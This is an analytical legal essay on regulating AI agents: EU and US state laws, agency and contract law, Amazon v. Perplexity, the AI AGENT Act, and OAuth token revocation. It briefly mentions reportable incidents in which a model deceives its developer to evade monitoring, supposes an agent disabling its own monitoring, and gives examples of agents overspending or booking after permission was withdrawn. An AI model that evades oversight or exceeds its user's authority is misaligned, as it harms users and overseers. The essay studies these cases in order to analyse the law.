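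The European Commission's new power to demand access to advanced models applied from 2 August 2026, and its evaluation unit had only 36 people, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that in November the Commission approached OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

### When the European duties apply

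The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, days before the high-risk duties were due to begin. The EU's legislators postponed those duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Steptoe stresses that the legislators left in place the prohibitions, the duties on general-purpose models and the general start date for transparency. The consolidated timetable, partly reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, is now as follows.

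| Date | Duties that start to apply | Effect on the two agents |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Prohibited practices and staff knowledge of AI | Both |
| 2 August 2025 | General-purpose models | The models beneath both |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including transparency and fines for model providers | Both |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk systems in the Annex III areas | The recruitment agent |
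| 2 August 2028 | High-risk systems in regulated products | Neither |

In December 2026, the Act does not yet require the provider of a recruitment agent to build in a way to stop it. A system already on the market when the high-risk duties begin stays exempt until its design changes significantly, and the exemption also covers further units of the same type and model. However, systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

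It is unclear how long this exemption would last for an agent. A provider that launched a recruitment agent in November 2027 might replace the underlying model a few months later, and the amending regulation does not specify whether that is a significant change of design. An agent's behaviour can also change without a redesign, as it accumulates memory and responds to feedback. Nannini and colleagues identify a similar difficulty elsewhere in the Act, where providers must distinguish adaptation they anticipated from a modification substantial enough to require a new assessment.

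### Four American state laws, and the United Kingdom

The United States has no federal statute on stopping AI systems, and the main state laws deal with other matters. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most computationally demanding models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state. According to Perez, these incidents include a loss of control that causes death or injury. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

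New York's RAISE Act defines a reportable incident in the same way. The legislature replaced the original 2025 text in March 2026, and the new version takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under either law, a developer whose agent had disabled its own monitoring might have to file a report but could leave the agent running. Neither law would require a report if an agent ruined a user's holiday.

Texas's HB 149 mainly prohibits developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to do certain things, such as encourage self-harm or crime or discriminate unlawfully. A state agency can suspend a violator's licence to carry on an activity, and a court can issue an injunction against further violations, which could in practice force a company to take a product offline. But an injunction requires unlawful conduct by a person or company, so an agent that malfunctions does not trigger one if its provider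 had only good intentions.

Colorado's SB 26-189, passed in 2026, covers automated decision-making technology used in consequential decisions. It is the most likely of the four to affect the employer's recruitment agent, because hiring is a standard example of a consequential decision and booking a flight is not. Perez finds no provision in it for halting a system, and describes the duties in state AI laws generally as reporting, assessment or disclosure.

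None of the four laws makes a malfunction grounds for stopping a running agent, and none requires providers to be able to stop one. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of large models to be able to shut them down fully, but the governor vetoed it.

The closest American rule in force is in California's AI Transparency Act. If a provider learns that a licensee has disabled the system's ability to mark its output as AI-generated, the provider must revoke the licence within 96 hours and the licensee must stop using the system, though other licensees can continue to use it. Twelve states have also passed laws on companion chatbots. A company that runs one must make clear that it is not human, and must direct anyone who expresses suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. Perez found that none of these laws requires the company to end the conversation.

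The United Kingdom had no binding AI statute as of July 2026, according to Perez. An agent there falls under general law, such as data-protection and consumer law.

### Seven of forty instruments

Perez's survey is the broadest available test of how much law requires anyone to stop an AI system. Seven of the forty instruments it covers contain a binding requirement: the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese measures, two Korean framework acts and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence. Only the requirements in the EU Act, the older Korean act and the Vietnamese law apply to a system in operation. The other four apply to a service or to someone's use of a system.

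Perez counted a provision if it gave someone the power to order an interruption of a system or service, or required someone to carry out an interruption or make one possible. The count included enacted laws that do not yet apply. Among these are the two EU provisions that concern a running system, the stop button and the deployer's duty to suspend use, because legislators postponed that part of the Act until December 2027. For now, only the Korean and Vietnamese laws apply.

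The figure of seven in forty also depends on which entries are counted. Twelve of the forty are international instruments, technical standards or company policies, most of which are not binding. Another thirteen are the companion-chatbot statutes, which Perez counts separately although they address the same problem. If the twelve are left out and the statutes count as one entry, as they do in Perez's own table, sixteen national and regional entries remain. Seven of those, nearly half, contain a binding stop, but only three contain one for systems in operation, which is still a small share.

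Perez's survey excludes measures against a single user, such as the Chinese rule that an AI companion service must end when its user asks to leave. It also excludes laws on older activities that now involve AI. Texas, for example, requires its authorities to suspend, cancel or restrict the authorisation of a driverless vehicle that is unsafe to operate, but this provision is in the state's transport code. General enforcement remedies, such as Texas's injunctions, are excluded too. The survey includes Korea's newer act because the minister can order a company to stop violating the act's safety duties, and obeying might mean withdrawing the system. The difference between the Texas injunctions and the Korean orders is small, and a different researcher might have counted six or eight.

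The survey covers only stopping, so it is not evidence about the other two duties. It would not count a law that let the traveller cut off the agent's access to her payment account while the agent kept running, or a law that required her to supervise the agent. The survey supports the claim that few AI laws require a stop, but it does not show how far data-protection, payment or contract law already lets people restrain their agents.

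### Whether technology-neutral law is enough

Nannini and colleagues argue that the EU's legislators deliberately left out a category for agents, defining AI systems by function so that the definition would not need rewriting whenever engineers changed the design. China's definition refers to memory and so risks becoming outdated as designs change. The EU's AI Act can still be strict on agents without naming them. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. Selling one would be unlawful once those requirements apply. Steptoe adds that the Act is only one of several overlapping EU laws that govern agents.

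Gardhouse and colleagues agree that most agents are AI systems, but object that the Act presupposes systems with clear boundaries, stable risks and a settled division of roles. They illustrate the problem with an experiment in which Anthropic had its Claude model run an office vending machine. Claude found suppliers and managed the stock, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to employees who asked for them. An improved version at the *Wall Street Journal* lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. The Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate. Engineers can check an image classifier's accuracy against labelled pictures, but they have no equivalent set of correct answers for a month of stocking and pricing decisions.

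The example also shows a gap in the Act's coverage. Running a vending machine is not an Annex III use, so an agent built only for that purpose would not have to meet the accuracy requirement at all. Gardhouse and colleagues mostly analyse agents that are both high-risk and built on a systemic-risk model. The Act covers these agents best, but they find its requirements a poor fit even here.

Technical standards could make the Act suit agents better without any change to its text. The draft standard on risk management requires providers to take a system's autonomy into account. But Nannini and colleagues also cite a report by The Future Society, a policy organisation, which concluded that the standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents".

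The defenders of neutral law are right about scope, and few dispute it. It is harder to decide what should trigger the duties. Annex III classifies systems by field of use, so the trip-booking agent is not high-risk merely because it can spend money and write to strangers in the traveller's name. The Zhejiang University draft in China instead attaches safeguards to risky actions in any field.

Sorting agents by field is defensible. Otherwise, a firm selling a simple shopping assistant would need the same risk-management system as one selling an agent that screens job applicants, even though a customer can often recover the cost of a bad purchase. The defence is weaker for an agent with access to someone's whole inbox, because a refund does not restore deleted messages or retract published ones. The Commission's draft guidelines would bring many general assistants under the high-risk duties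 anyway. If the final version does the same, the main gap will be specialised agents like the travel firm's, which can do serious damage while serving a purpose the Act treats as harmless.

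## What a user authorises an agent to do

The EU AI Act places few duties on an ordinary trip-booking agent, so what the agent may lawfully do depends largely on the permission the traveller gives it. The law of agency, which courts developed for people who act on behalf of others, has rules for such permissions. Around 2000, American legislatures added statutes on contracts that software makes. In a newer dispute, some website owners refuse to admit agents even when the customer has authorised the visit.

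### Authority in the law of agency

In law, an agent is someone who agrees to act for another person, the principal, under that person's control. If a shop owner hires a buyer, the orders the buyer places with suppliers bind the owner, provided the buyer had authority to place them.

The owner gives actual authority through what she communicates to the buyer. It is express if she states it, for example by telling him to spend up to 5,000 euros restocking the shelves. Authority that follows from the task is implied, so he may also arrange delivery even though nobody mentioned it. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute, bases actual authority on what the agent reasonably believed the principal wanted. So a buyer who knows that the shop is about to close for a month cannot rely on a standing instruction to order fresh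 milk.

Apparent authority depends on what the third party reasonably believes. Suppose the owner tells a supplier that the buyer handles all her orders, but never mentions the 5,000-euro limit. If he orders goods for 8,000 euros, the supplier can hold her to the contract, and she has to recover any loss from him. The supplier's belief must come from something the owner said or did, since the buyer cannot create authority by claiming to have it. The rule puts the risk of an undisclosed limit on the owner, who chose the buyer and could have warned the supplier.

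A principal can also approve an unauthorised act afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. If the owner learns of the oversized order and then sells the surplus goods, she has probably ratified the order.

### What carries over to software

An AI agent is not an agent in the legal sense. It is not a legal person, so it cannot agree to act for anyone, owe duties or pay damages. The Restatement (Third) of Agency treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it.

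Agency law's idea of a limited permission applies easily to AI agents, as does its practice of reading an instruction in light of its purpose. The test for actual authority needs adapting, because it depends on what the agent reasonably believed. A court could ask instead what a sensible human assistant would have understood from the same instruction and information. The sanctions on human agents do not carry over. A buyer who overspends may lose his job or be sued, which gives him a reason to ask first. A program has no job or money to lose, so any legal pressure has to fall on its provider or user.

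Software arguably has little need for these sanctions, because its design can limit an agent more firmly than legal duties limit a person. If the buyer ignores the shop owner's 5,000-euro cap, the owner has to discover the breach, prove it and collect the money. A payment account with the same cap blocks any order above it. Software permissions can also be far narrower than anyone would bother to set for an employee, such as one payment to one airline before midnight. An agent can also carry a digitally signed statement of its permission, which the supplier's system checks before accepting an order. A supplier that has seen the cap cannot claim to have believed the agent had more authority, so the principal would less often be held to an order that exceeded a secret limit.

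The argument works well for prices, payees and dates, which a program can check, but less well for purposes. Implied authority exists because no principal can list in advance every step a task will need, and neither can the traveller. If she sets limits tight enough to exclude every unwanted purchase, she will get so many approval requests that she may stop reading them. The three classes of decision in China's May Opinions do not avoid this problem, since somebody still has to assign each decision to a class. Design can therefore replace much of the law on spending limits, but a court would still need something like implied authority to decide what "book my trip" covers.

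### Contracts that nobody read

American legislatures dealt with part of this long before language models. The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model legislation for the states, completed the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) in 1999. Every state has adopted it except New York, which has its own statute. UETA applies only between parties who have agreed to deal electronically, though a court can infer that agreement from their conduct.

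UETA defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that a person uses to start an action, or respond to electronic records, without an individual reviewing it. The drafters were thinking of systems that follow fixed rules, such as automatic ordering systems. But in their official comments they also anticipated programs that learn from experience and devise new instructions, and they left courts free to read the definition to cover such programs. The trip-booking agent fits the definition fairly easily.

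Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual was aware of their actions or reviewed the resulting terms. An individual can also form a contract with an electronic agent, for example by clicking a button that she knows will complete a purchase. According to the comments, the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine. Without section 14, a traveller might argue that she has no contract because she agreed to nothing. Ordinary contract law, including any rules against unfair terms, still governs the content of the contract, so section 14 does not make every term enforceable.

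The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 similarly prohibits denying a contract legal effect solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, so long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The Act does not specify when an AI agent's action is attributable to its user. UETA's section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was her act. Under the comments, her electronic agent's actions count as her own, on the ground that whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for its results.

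This makes it hard to say that an electronic agent exceeded its authority. A human buyer can disobey instructions, but the drafters saw an electronic agent as a tool whose results are attributed to whoever set it to work. That was reasonable for a stock-control program that reordered printer paper when stock fell below a fixed level. It is harsher on a user whose agent chooses its own steps, because she cannot check a rule beforehand to see what the agent will buy.

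Under Section 10, an individual who makes an error in dealing with another person's electronic agent can avoid the result if the agent gave her no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. She must also notify the other party promptly once she learns of the error, take reasonable steps to return whatever she received, and not have benefited from it. For example, a customer types 11 tickets instead of 1 on an airline's website, and the site charges her at once without a confirmation page. If she reports the error promptly and uses none of the tickets, she can avoid the purchase. A seller cannot remove this right by contract, but can prevent it from arising by adding a page where customers review their orders.

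### A 990-euro fare and unrequested insurance

Suppose the traveller tells her agent to book a trip for under 1,000 euros, and American law governs the purchases. The agent buys a non-refundable fare for 990 euros and then travel insurance, which nobody had mentioned, for 25 euros.

If a human assistant had bought the fare, his authority would depend on what the trip involved. For a day trip, the price is within the limit, and non-refundable tickets are common enough that he could reasonably think one acceptable. If the trip included a hotel, the remaining 10 euros would not pay for it, and he could hardly believe that the traveller wanted this ticket. A calendar entry describing the meeting as provisional would also count against a non-refundable fare. The agent has access to that calendar, so it is fair to compare it with a sensible assistant.

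The insurance is harder to justify, because it isn't needed to book a flight and it takes the total to 1,015 euros, which is over the limit. If the traveller had insured all her earlier trips, or her employer's travel policy required insurance, the instruction might imply permission to buy it, but it would not imply permission to exceed the limit.

These distinctions will probably not help her much against the sellers. Apparent authority is an awkward fit because it requires the airline to believe that it is dealing with someone's agent. If the agent looks like an ordinary browser, the airline believes it is dealing with the traveller herself. A court could bind her more directly by treating the agent as her tool and the order as her own. She would be in a stronger position if the agent had presented a signed permission limited to flights, because an insurer that received it and still accepted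 the order could not reasonably claim that it did not know about the limit.

Section 10 does not clearly release her either. She made no error in dealing with the sellers' systems, because her own agent placed both orders. Even if a court extended the section to errors by a customer's agent, a checkout page listing the insurance would weaken her case, because it offers an opportunity to correct the error, even though only a program processed it. She would then have to rely on the general law of mistake, which usually releases someone from her own mistake only if the other side caused it or had reason to know of it, or if enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. An insurer whose website added the policy to the basket by default might have caused the mistake.

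If the bank enforced the 1,000-euro limit, the insurance payment would fail, but a payment for an 8-euro policy, which the traveller didn't want either, would go through. Restricting the payment key to airlines and hotels would block payments to a separate insurer, but not to an airline that sold the insurance with the ticket. If she discovered the policy, said nothing and later claimed on it, she would probably have ratified the purchase.

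### When the website objects

A user's permission may not be enough if the agent has to enter someone else's computer system. *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) concerned a website that gathered people's social-media contacts in one place and caused messages to go out on Facebook with its users' consent. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, compared the website to a man who borrows a friend's key to a safe-deposit box. He also needs the bank's permission to enter the building, and the bank can turn him away if he arrives with a shotgun. The court held Power Ventures liable under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal anti-hacking statute, for continuing after Facebook had ordered it to stop.

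Amazon invoked that case against Perplexity, an AI company whose web browser, Comet, contains an agent that can shop for the user. Before the launch, Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive that the company's AI products were not allowed in its store. In a letter of 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) complained that Comet made shopping worse, for example by not offering to add products to an existing delivery. It also objected that Perplexity claimed broad rights to collect customers' passwords and payment details but disclaimed responsibility for keeping them secure. The main dispute was over whether the agent should identify itself. Browsers normally send websites a short line of text describing themselves, and Perplexity declined to use this text to disclose that an agent was active. Disclosure would have allowed Amazon to block the agent.

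Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, and Perplexity described its agent differently in public and in court. In public, it accused Amazon of not believing in the customer's right to hire "an assistant or an employee", Customer Experience Dive reported. In court, it called the agent "mere computer software" with no intent beyond the user's directions. Comparing the agent to an employee suggests that customers may choose anyone to shop for them, but calling it software suggests that only the customer is using the store.

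Judge Maxine Chesney accepted Amazon's argument on 9 March 2026 and granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies until the case is decided. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that she found that Amazon had not authorised Comet's access, whatever permission the user had given. The agent therefore needs double permission, from both its user and the website. Her order barred Perplexity from using AI agents on Amazon's systems and required it to destroy the data they had obtained, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). The Ninth Circuit suspended the order while it considered Perplexity's appeal.

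On 4 August 2026 a three-judge panel set the injunction aside. Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, based the decision on the word "access" and did not decide whose consent an agent needs. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. "Whoever" means a person or a company, and the agent is a tool, so the court had to decide who had used it to enter Amazon's computers. Comet runs on the customer's machine. It sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site, but on the evidence presented, those servers never contact Amazon's directly. The customer therefore accessed Amazon's computers with the agent's help, and Perplexity probably did not access them.

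The judges also noted that courts must read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour. Under Amazon's reading, ordinary customers might have faced prosecution for helping Perplexity access the store. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) had already called the March decision "a shockingly poor effort" to apply the statute to agents. The Software & Information Industry Association, by contrast, argued that the panel had overlooked evidence of Perplexity's control over Comet. It warned of "profound uncertainty" about when an operator is responsible for its agent, as quoted in MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026).

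The ruling is narrow. It left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, and whether a company might control an agent so closely that the company itself enters the website. Where the agent runs may also matter. The travel firm's agent in the earlier example runs on the firm's own servers, which contact the airline directly. An agent on a virtual computer hosted by its provider likewise contacts websites from the provider's servers. A court could distinguish both from Comet, even though the user's instruction is the same. The ruling also doesn't settle what happens when nobody intends the access. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, the law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing in autumn 2026 that hacking laws are poorly equipped to extend liability to agents, partly because the CFAA requires intentional access.

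On 18 August, Amazon asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the legal writer Yona. The court left its August ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The dispute then returned to the trial court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. According to Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, the new complaint relies on contract law instead of hacking law. Amazon now accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that server evidence contradicts. If Amazon proves this, it could argue that the August ruling rested on mistaken facts.

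Contract law may give websites much of the control over agents that Amazon has so far failed to get under hacking law. The Ninth Circuit noted that its decision did not stop Amazon from regulating access through its terms of service for customers. That same September, Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, with a message saying that unauthorised agents violate the conditions its customers have accepted. Meta had declined a request to remove Amazon from Muse. The practical risk therefore moves to the user, who has not committed a crime but may have broken her contract with the shop by sending an agent. The shop might close her account.

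Amazon argues that businesses should have a right to refuse agents, because a company offering to buy from other businesses should do so openly and respect their decisions about taking part. It compares agents to food-delivery apps, which need the restaurants' cooperation. It also objects that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details, though Meta says that Muse cannot see passwords or payment methods. Security is a good reason to demand identification, but it justifies a complete ban only if the danger is real. Amazon's evidence against Comet was thin. Perplexity argued that Amazon's own expert could not fully reproduce the risks, and only one of the risks he listed involved a shopping site, which was not Amazon's. Amazon also sells its own shopping agents, so a right to refuse would let it exclude competitors.

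The same question has arisen in China. In a 2016 case between Weibo, a microblogging platform, and Maimai, a professional network, the Beijing Intellectual Property Court held that a company needs three consents to take user data through another platform's interface. The user must agree to the platform collecting the data, the platform must agree to share it, and the user must agree to the other company using it. In December 2025, ByteDance released a phone assistant that operated other companies' apps by reading the screen and tapping as a person would. Some users soon reported that WeChat had logged them out, and ByteDance stopped the assistant from operating WeChat and restricted its use of financial apps.

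Under what Chinese lawyers call double authorisation, an assistant would need consent from both the user and the app's operator. Supporters cite fraud and the privacy of other people whose messages appear on the screen. Critics reply that a dominant app could refuse consent to keep out rival assistants. The Maimai judgment dealt with data passing through an interface that the platform had opened to partners, so it does not settle the question for assistants that tap the screen, which need no such interface.

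### The AI AGENT Act

A bill in the US Senate would remove most of the veto that large websites have. Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act as S. 5051 on 21 July 2026, building on a discussion draft of 29 June (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027. The details below come from the June draft, and the wording in the introduced bill may differ.

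Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) would give users of large online platforms a right to appoint a "custodial user agent". This is software that a user has expressly authorised to deal with a platform on her behalf, within documented limits and under an authorisation she can revoke. The agent could shop, post and change account settings on the same terms as the user. A platform counts as large if it had more than 50 million American customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. Amazon would almost certainly qualify, but most hotels would not, so smaller sites could still refuse the traveller's agent.

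Supervision by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection agency, would largely replace the platform's consent. The agent's provider would have to register with the FTC before the agent used a platform's interface, possibly just by attesting that it complies. The FTC or an approved certification body would then have 180 days to evaluate the registration. It is unclear whether the agent could operate in the meantime. The FTC could remove a provider from the register if the provider or its agent broke the rules.

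A platform could block an agent if its provider had not registered, if the agent repeatedly aided fraud, or if the customer had withdrawn consent. It could also set privacy and security standards, but only those reasonably necessary to address a threat to the platform or to user data. Anyone it refused on those grounds would have a provisional 14 days to fix the problem and could appeal to the FTC. The platform could charge fees for heavy use in proportion to its costs. Under these rules, Amazon could not rely on its conditions of use alone to exclude a registered agent.

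The draft's definition of a provider includes a person who runs an agent only for herself. Under a literal reading, a hobbyist with a shopping agent on her laptop would have to register with a federal agency before using it on a large platform's interface.

Senator Mark Warner (2026) summarises the agent's obligations as a duty of loyalty to its user. These obligations resemble those of a fiduciary, who must by law put another person's interests first, although the draft does not use that word. An agent may not benefit itself at the user's expense, cause her reasonably foreseeable harm, or act against her directions or reasonable expectations. It must use the care of an ordinarily prudent person, keep real-time records that she can see, and use her data only for the service she requested. It may pass its authority to another company's agent only with her express, specific and revocable permission.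 No contract or consent form can waive these duties.

These duties settle some of the questions that the older statutes leave open. Buying insurance that the traveller never mentioned would probably go against her reasonable expectations, and a clause in the provider's terms allowing "related purchases" would not change that. But the draft would not cancel the policy or refund the 25 euros. She could complain to the FTC, which would enforce the act, but she could not sue under it herself. A working group of federal agencies would propose ways to protect businesses and the government, but not users like her, from harm caused by agents' "fraud, misuse, or genuine mistake".

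The draft also places the duties on the agent, which cannot be sued or fined. The provider must take reasonable measures to ensure that the agent complies, and becomes responsible for the agent's violations if they form a pattern. If an agent breaks a duty once, for example over an unwanted insurance policy, and its provider has taken reasonable care, there might therefore be no one to hold responsible.

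The draft is more specific about withdrawing authorisation than China's May Opinions. The FTC would have 180 days to make rules giving users a "transparent, easily implementable method" of withdrawing a delegation and a way to pass the withdrawal promptly to the platform. The national standards institute would identify or develop standards for communicating a withdrawal and carrying it out in real time. However, the draft provides only that a platform "may" cut off an agent whose user has withdrawn consent, so any duty to do so would have to come from the FTC's rules. The draft does not require providers to build a way of stopping the agent or mention orders already on their way.

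Supporters see the bill mainly as a way to open up markets. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation*, argues that truly independent agents could help people find better deals and get past manipulative web design. If platforms controlled the same technology, they could use it to steer what people do. The registry would depend on the FTC. Zweifel-Keegan reports that its chair, Andrew Ferguson, said in September 2026 that this was not the time for new laws on AI agents and that the FTC should first enforce the ones it has.

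## Withdrawing an agent's authorisation

A user who wants to withdraw an agent's access to her account will usually look for a "disconnect" button, whose effect depends on several companies. Someone has to revoke the agent's access credentials, extend the withdrawal to any sub-agents that received their own permissions, notify the connected services, and deal with orders already in progress. Agency law, payment law and data-protection law each govern part of this process, but none of them requires providers of AI agents in general to offer such a button.

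### Why some keys keep working

Many online services give programs access through OAuth, a family of technical standards that lets users connect a program without giving it their passwords. When the traveller connects her agent to a car-booking service, she logs in on the service's own page and approves the connection. The service's authorisation server, the computer that manages permissions, then issues two tokens, strings of characters that work as keys. The agent's program presents the access token with every request. When that token expires, often after an hour or so, the program uses a longer-lasting refresh token to get a new one without asking her again.

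*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) sets out the standard way to cancel these keys. The program sends the token to a designated address on the authorisation server. The server checks that the token belongs to that program and invalidates it immediately, though the change may take longer to reach some of a large service's machines. Services that follow the standard must be able to cancel refresh tokens. They "should" also be able to cancel access tokens, which in internet standards means that a service may leave out this ability if it has a good reason.

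The weaker wording allows for two designs of access token. One is a reference number, and a service that receives it must check with the authorisation server to find out what it permits. Once the server has cancelled the token, the next request fails. The other contains its own permissions and expiry time, usually with a digital signature, so a service can check it without contacting the server. That service will therefore keep accepting the token until it expires, even if the server has cancelled it.

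Service operators can close this gap with a private channel between the authorisation server and the services that accept its tokens. They can also make access tokens expire quickly. A five-minute token limits the danger to five minutes, but the program then has to renew it twelve times an hour for every connected service. Lodderstedt and colleagues let each operator choose based on its assessment of risk.

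A withdrawal can also fail if the program cancels only its access token, because the server may leave the refresh token valid and the program can use it to get a new access token immediately. Cancelling the refresh token is safer, because a server that can cancel access tokens should then cancel all those it issued under the same permission. The server's reply is poor evidence of cancellation, however, because it reports success even when the program submitted an invalid token. If a law required providers to prove that they had revoked a permission, showing that the service refused a trial request would be better evidence.

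In this procedure the agent's program sends the cancellation request, and a program that has malfunctioned may never send it. The user can usually also withdraw permission at the service itself, on a page that lists connected apps. This is more reliable because it does not depend on the agent, but she has to visit each service separately. Neither method works on an agent that acts inside her logged-in browser session or has kept her password. She would have to end the session and change the password.

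### Sub-agents and the companies behind them

If the main agent passes its own token to a sub-agent, cancelling that token shuts out both, but until then the sub-agent can do everything the main agent can. Under an OAuth standard from 2020, the main agent can instead exchange its token for a new one limited to, say, hotel bookings. Cancelling the first token does not automatically cancel the second, because the standard leaves that choice to each system. Limiting the sub-agent's access in this way may therefore make that access harder to revoke. If the sub-agent's operator books through its own account with a hotel website, there is no token of the traveller's to cancel, and the sub-agent will stop only when someone tells it to.

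A provider needs a current list of the permissions it has passed on, with the recipient and expiry time of each, to revoke them reliably. Following AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), guidance from Spain's data-protection authority, would keep that list short. The guidance advises organisations to let agents delegate privileges to one another only in predefined flows, and to limit how long an agent's credentials last.

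Legal rules on delegation apply to people and companies, not programs. The travel-software firm can be an agent in law if it has agreed to make bookings on the traveller's behalf, and so can another company that runs a sub-agent for it. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an agent may appoint a subagent only if it has authority to do so, and the agent is responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct.

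Article 169 of China's Civil Code, in China Justice Observer's translation, also requires the principal's consent. If the traveller has consented, she may instruct the second company directly, so she could tell it to stop. The travel firm is then liable only for its choice of that company and for its own instructions. If she has not consented, the travel firm is generally liable for what the second company does. Ticking a box that allows sub-agents would therefore let her stop them directly but would limit her claim against the travel firm.

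### From 10:01 to 10:45

Suppose the traveller with the half-booked trip banks in the EU, and her agent holds a self-contained token for the car-booking service. The service keeps her card on file. The token expires at 10:45, and a sub-agent on another company's server has a copy. Her bank, by contrast, checks every token with the authorisation server. At 10:02 she learns that her meeting has been cancelled and uses the travel firm's website to withdraw all the agent's permissions.

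| Time | Event | Effect of the withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| 9:50 | The agent buys a flight for 620 euros | None, because the purchase is complete |
| 10:01 | The bank receives the agent's order to pay the hotel 310 euros | None, because the bank already has the order |
| 10:02 | The traveller withdraws permission, and the servers cancel the refresh tokens | |
| 10:03 | The agent tries to pay 40 euros for a seat upgrade | Stopped, because the bank finds that the token is no longer valid |
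| 10:20 | The sub-agent books an airport car for 60 euros | Not stopped, because the car service checks the token without asking the server |
| 10:45 | The car-service token expires | The sub-agent can make no more bookings and cannot renew the token |

The withdrawal saves her 40 euros and leaves her with 990 euros of bookings for a trip she will not take. She has to pay for the flight because the agent had her permission when it bought the ticket, and she can recover only what the fare conditions allow. The EU's 14-day right to cancel online purchases would not help her even on a private trip, because it does not cover passenger transport or hotel rooms booked for particular dates.

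### The hotel payment

To protect the certainty of payments, the EU's second Payment Services Directive, which member states have written into national law, generally prevents a customer from revoking a payment order once her bank has received it. The traveller was a minute too late. If the agent had scheduled the payment for a later date, she could have revoked it until the end of the business day before that date.

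The cut-off can come even earlier, when the customer gives her consent. She cannot revoke a payment order after consenting to a licensed firm initiating it from her account or, when she pays by card through the hotel, after giving the hotel her consent. The bank can still agree to attempt a recall, but for a card payment through the hotel, the hotel must agree too. A recall may also come too late to intercept the money. Under the EU's rules on instant payments, the money reaches the recipient's account within ten seconds, so by 10:02 the hotel would have had it for most of a minute.

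The traveller therefore bears the 310 euros unless the hotel's terms let her cancel. A successful recall would return the money but would not end her contract with the hotel, which could still demand the price of the room.

Chinese contract law sets a similar cutoff for withdrawing the order itself. Under Article 137 of the Civil Code, an electronic message takes effect when it enters the system the recipient designated. Under Article 141, the sender can withdraw the message only if the withdrawal arrives before the message or at the same time. A withdrawal sent a minute after the order reached the hotel's booking system would fail.

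European payment law is more useful against payments made after the withdrawal. A customer can withdraw her consent to a whole series of payments. Any later payment in the series then counts as unauthorised, and the bank must normally refund it by the end of the next business day. But the directive lets the customer and her bank agree on the procedure for giving consent. The traveller clicked a button on the travel firm's website, so the bank could argue that it was never told of the withdrawal.

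### The airport car

The 60-euro car booking is the hardest of the three, because the sub-agent made it 18 minutes after the traveller withdrew permission. Under the American Law Institute's rules, a principal can revoke an agent's actual authority at any time, even after promising not to, with narrow exceptions such as a power given as security for a debt. Revocation takes effect when the agent has notice of it. For a program, that is presumably when the instruction reaches the travel firm, in this case at 10:02.

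Apparent authority continues after actual authority ends, for as long as the third party can reasonably believe that the agent is authorised. At 10:20 the car service saw a valid token that the traveller had approved, and nobody had told it of any change, so she is probably bound by the booking. If the travel firm had told the car service of the withdrawal at 10:03, she would probably not have had to pay, because a service that knows of a withdrawal cannot reasonably rely on the old permission.

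The traveller could reply that the car service chose tokens that nobody can cancel, and so should bear the risk. This argument is stronger for a token that lasts a month than for one that lasts an hour, which is a normal lifetime. A court would probably accept a short delay as necessary for the system to work.

China's Civil Code leads to a similar result. The agency ends when the principal withdraws it (Article 173), but the agent's later acts still bind her if the other party had reason to believe that the authority continued (Article 172). The Supreme People's Court added in 2022 that the other party must not have been negligent, so the traveller could make the same argument about token design.

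Under German law, if a principal gives her agent a signed document granting authority and the agent shows it to a third party, the authority remains effective towards that third party until she gets the document back or has it declared void. The exception is when the third party knows or should know that the authority has ended. A self-contained token resembles such a document, but a program can copy it, so other copies may remain after the principal gets one back.

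The traveller will probably have to pay the car service first and then seek the 60 euros from the travel firm, which knew of the withdrawal and did not pass it on. Whether she succeeds depends on her contract with the firm and on how much care the law required of it.

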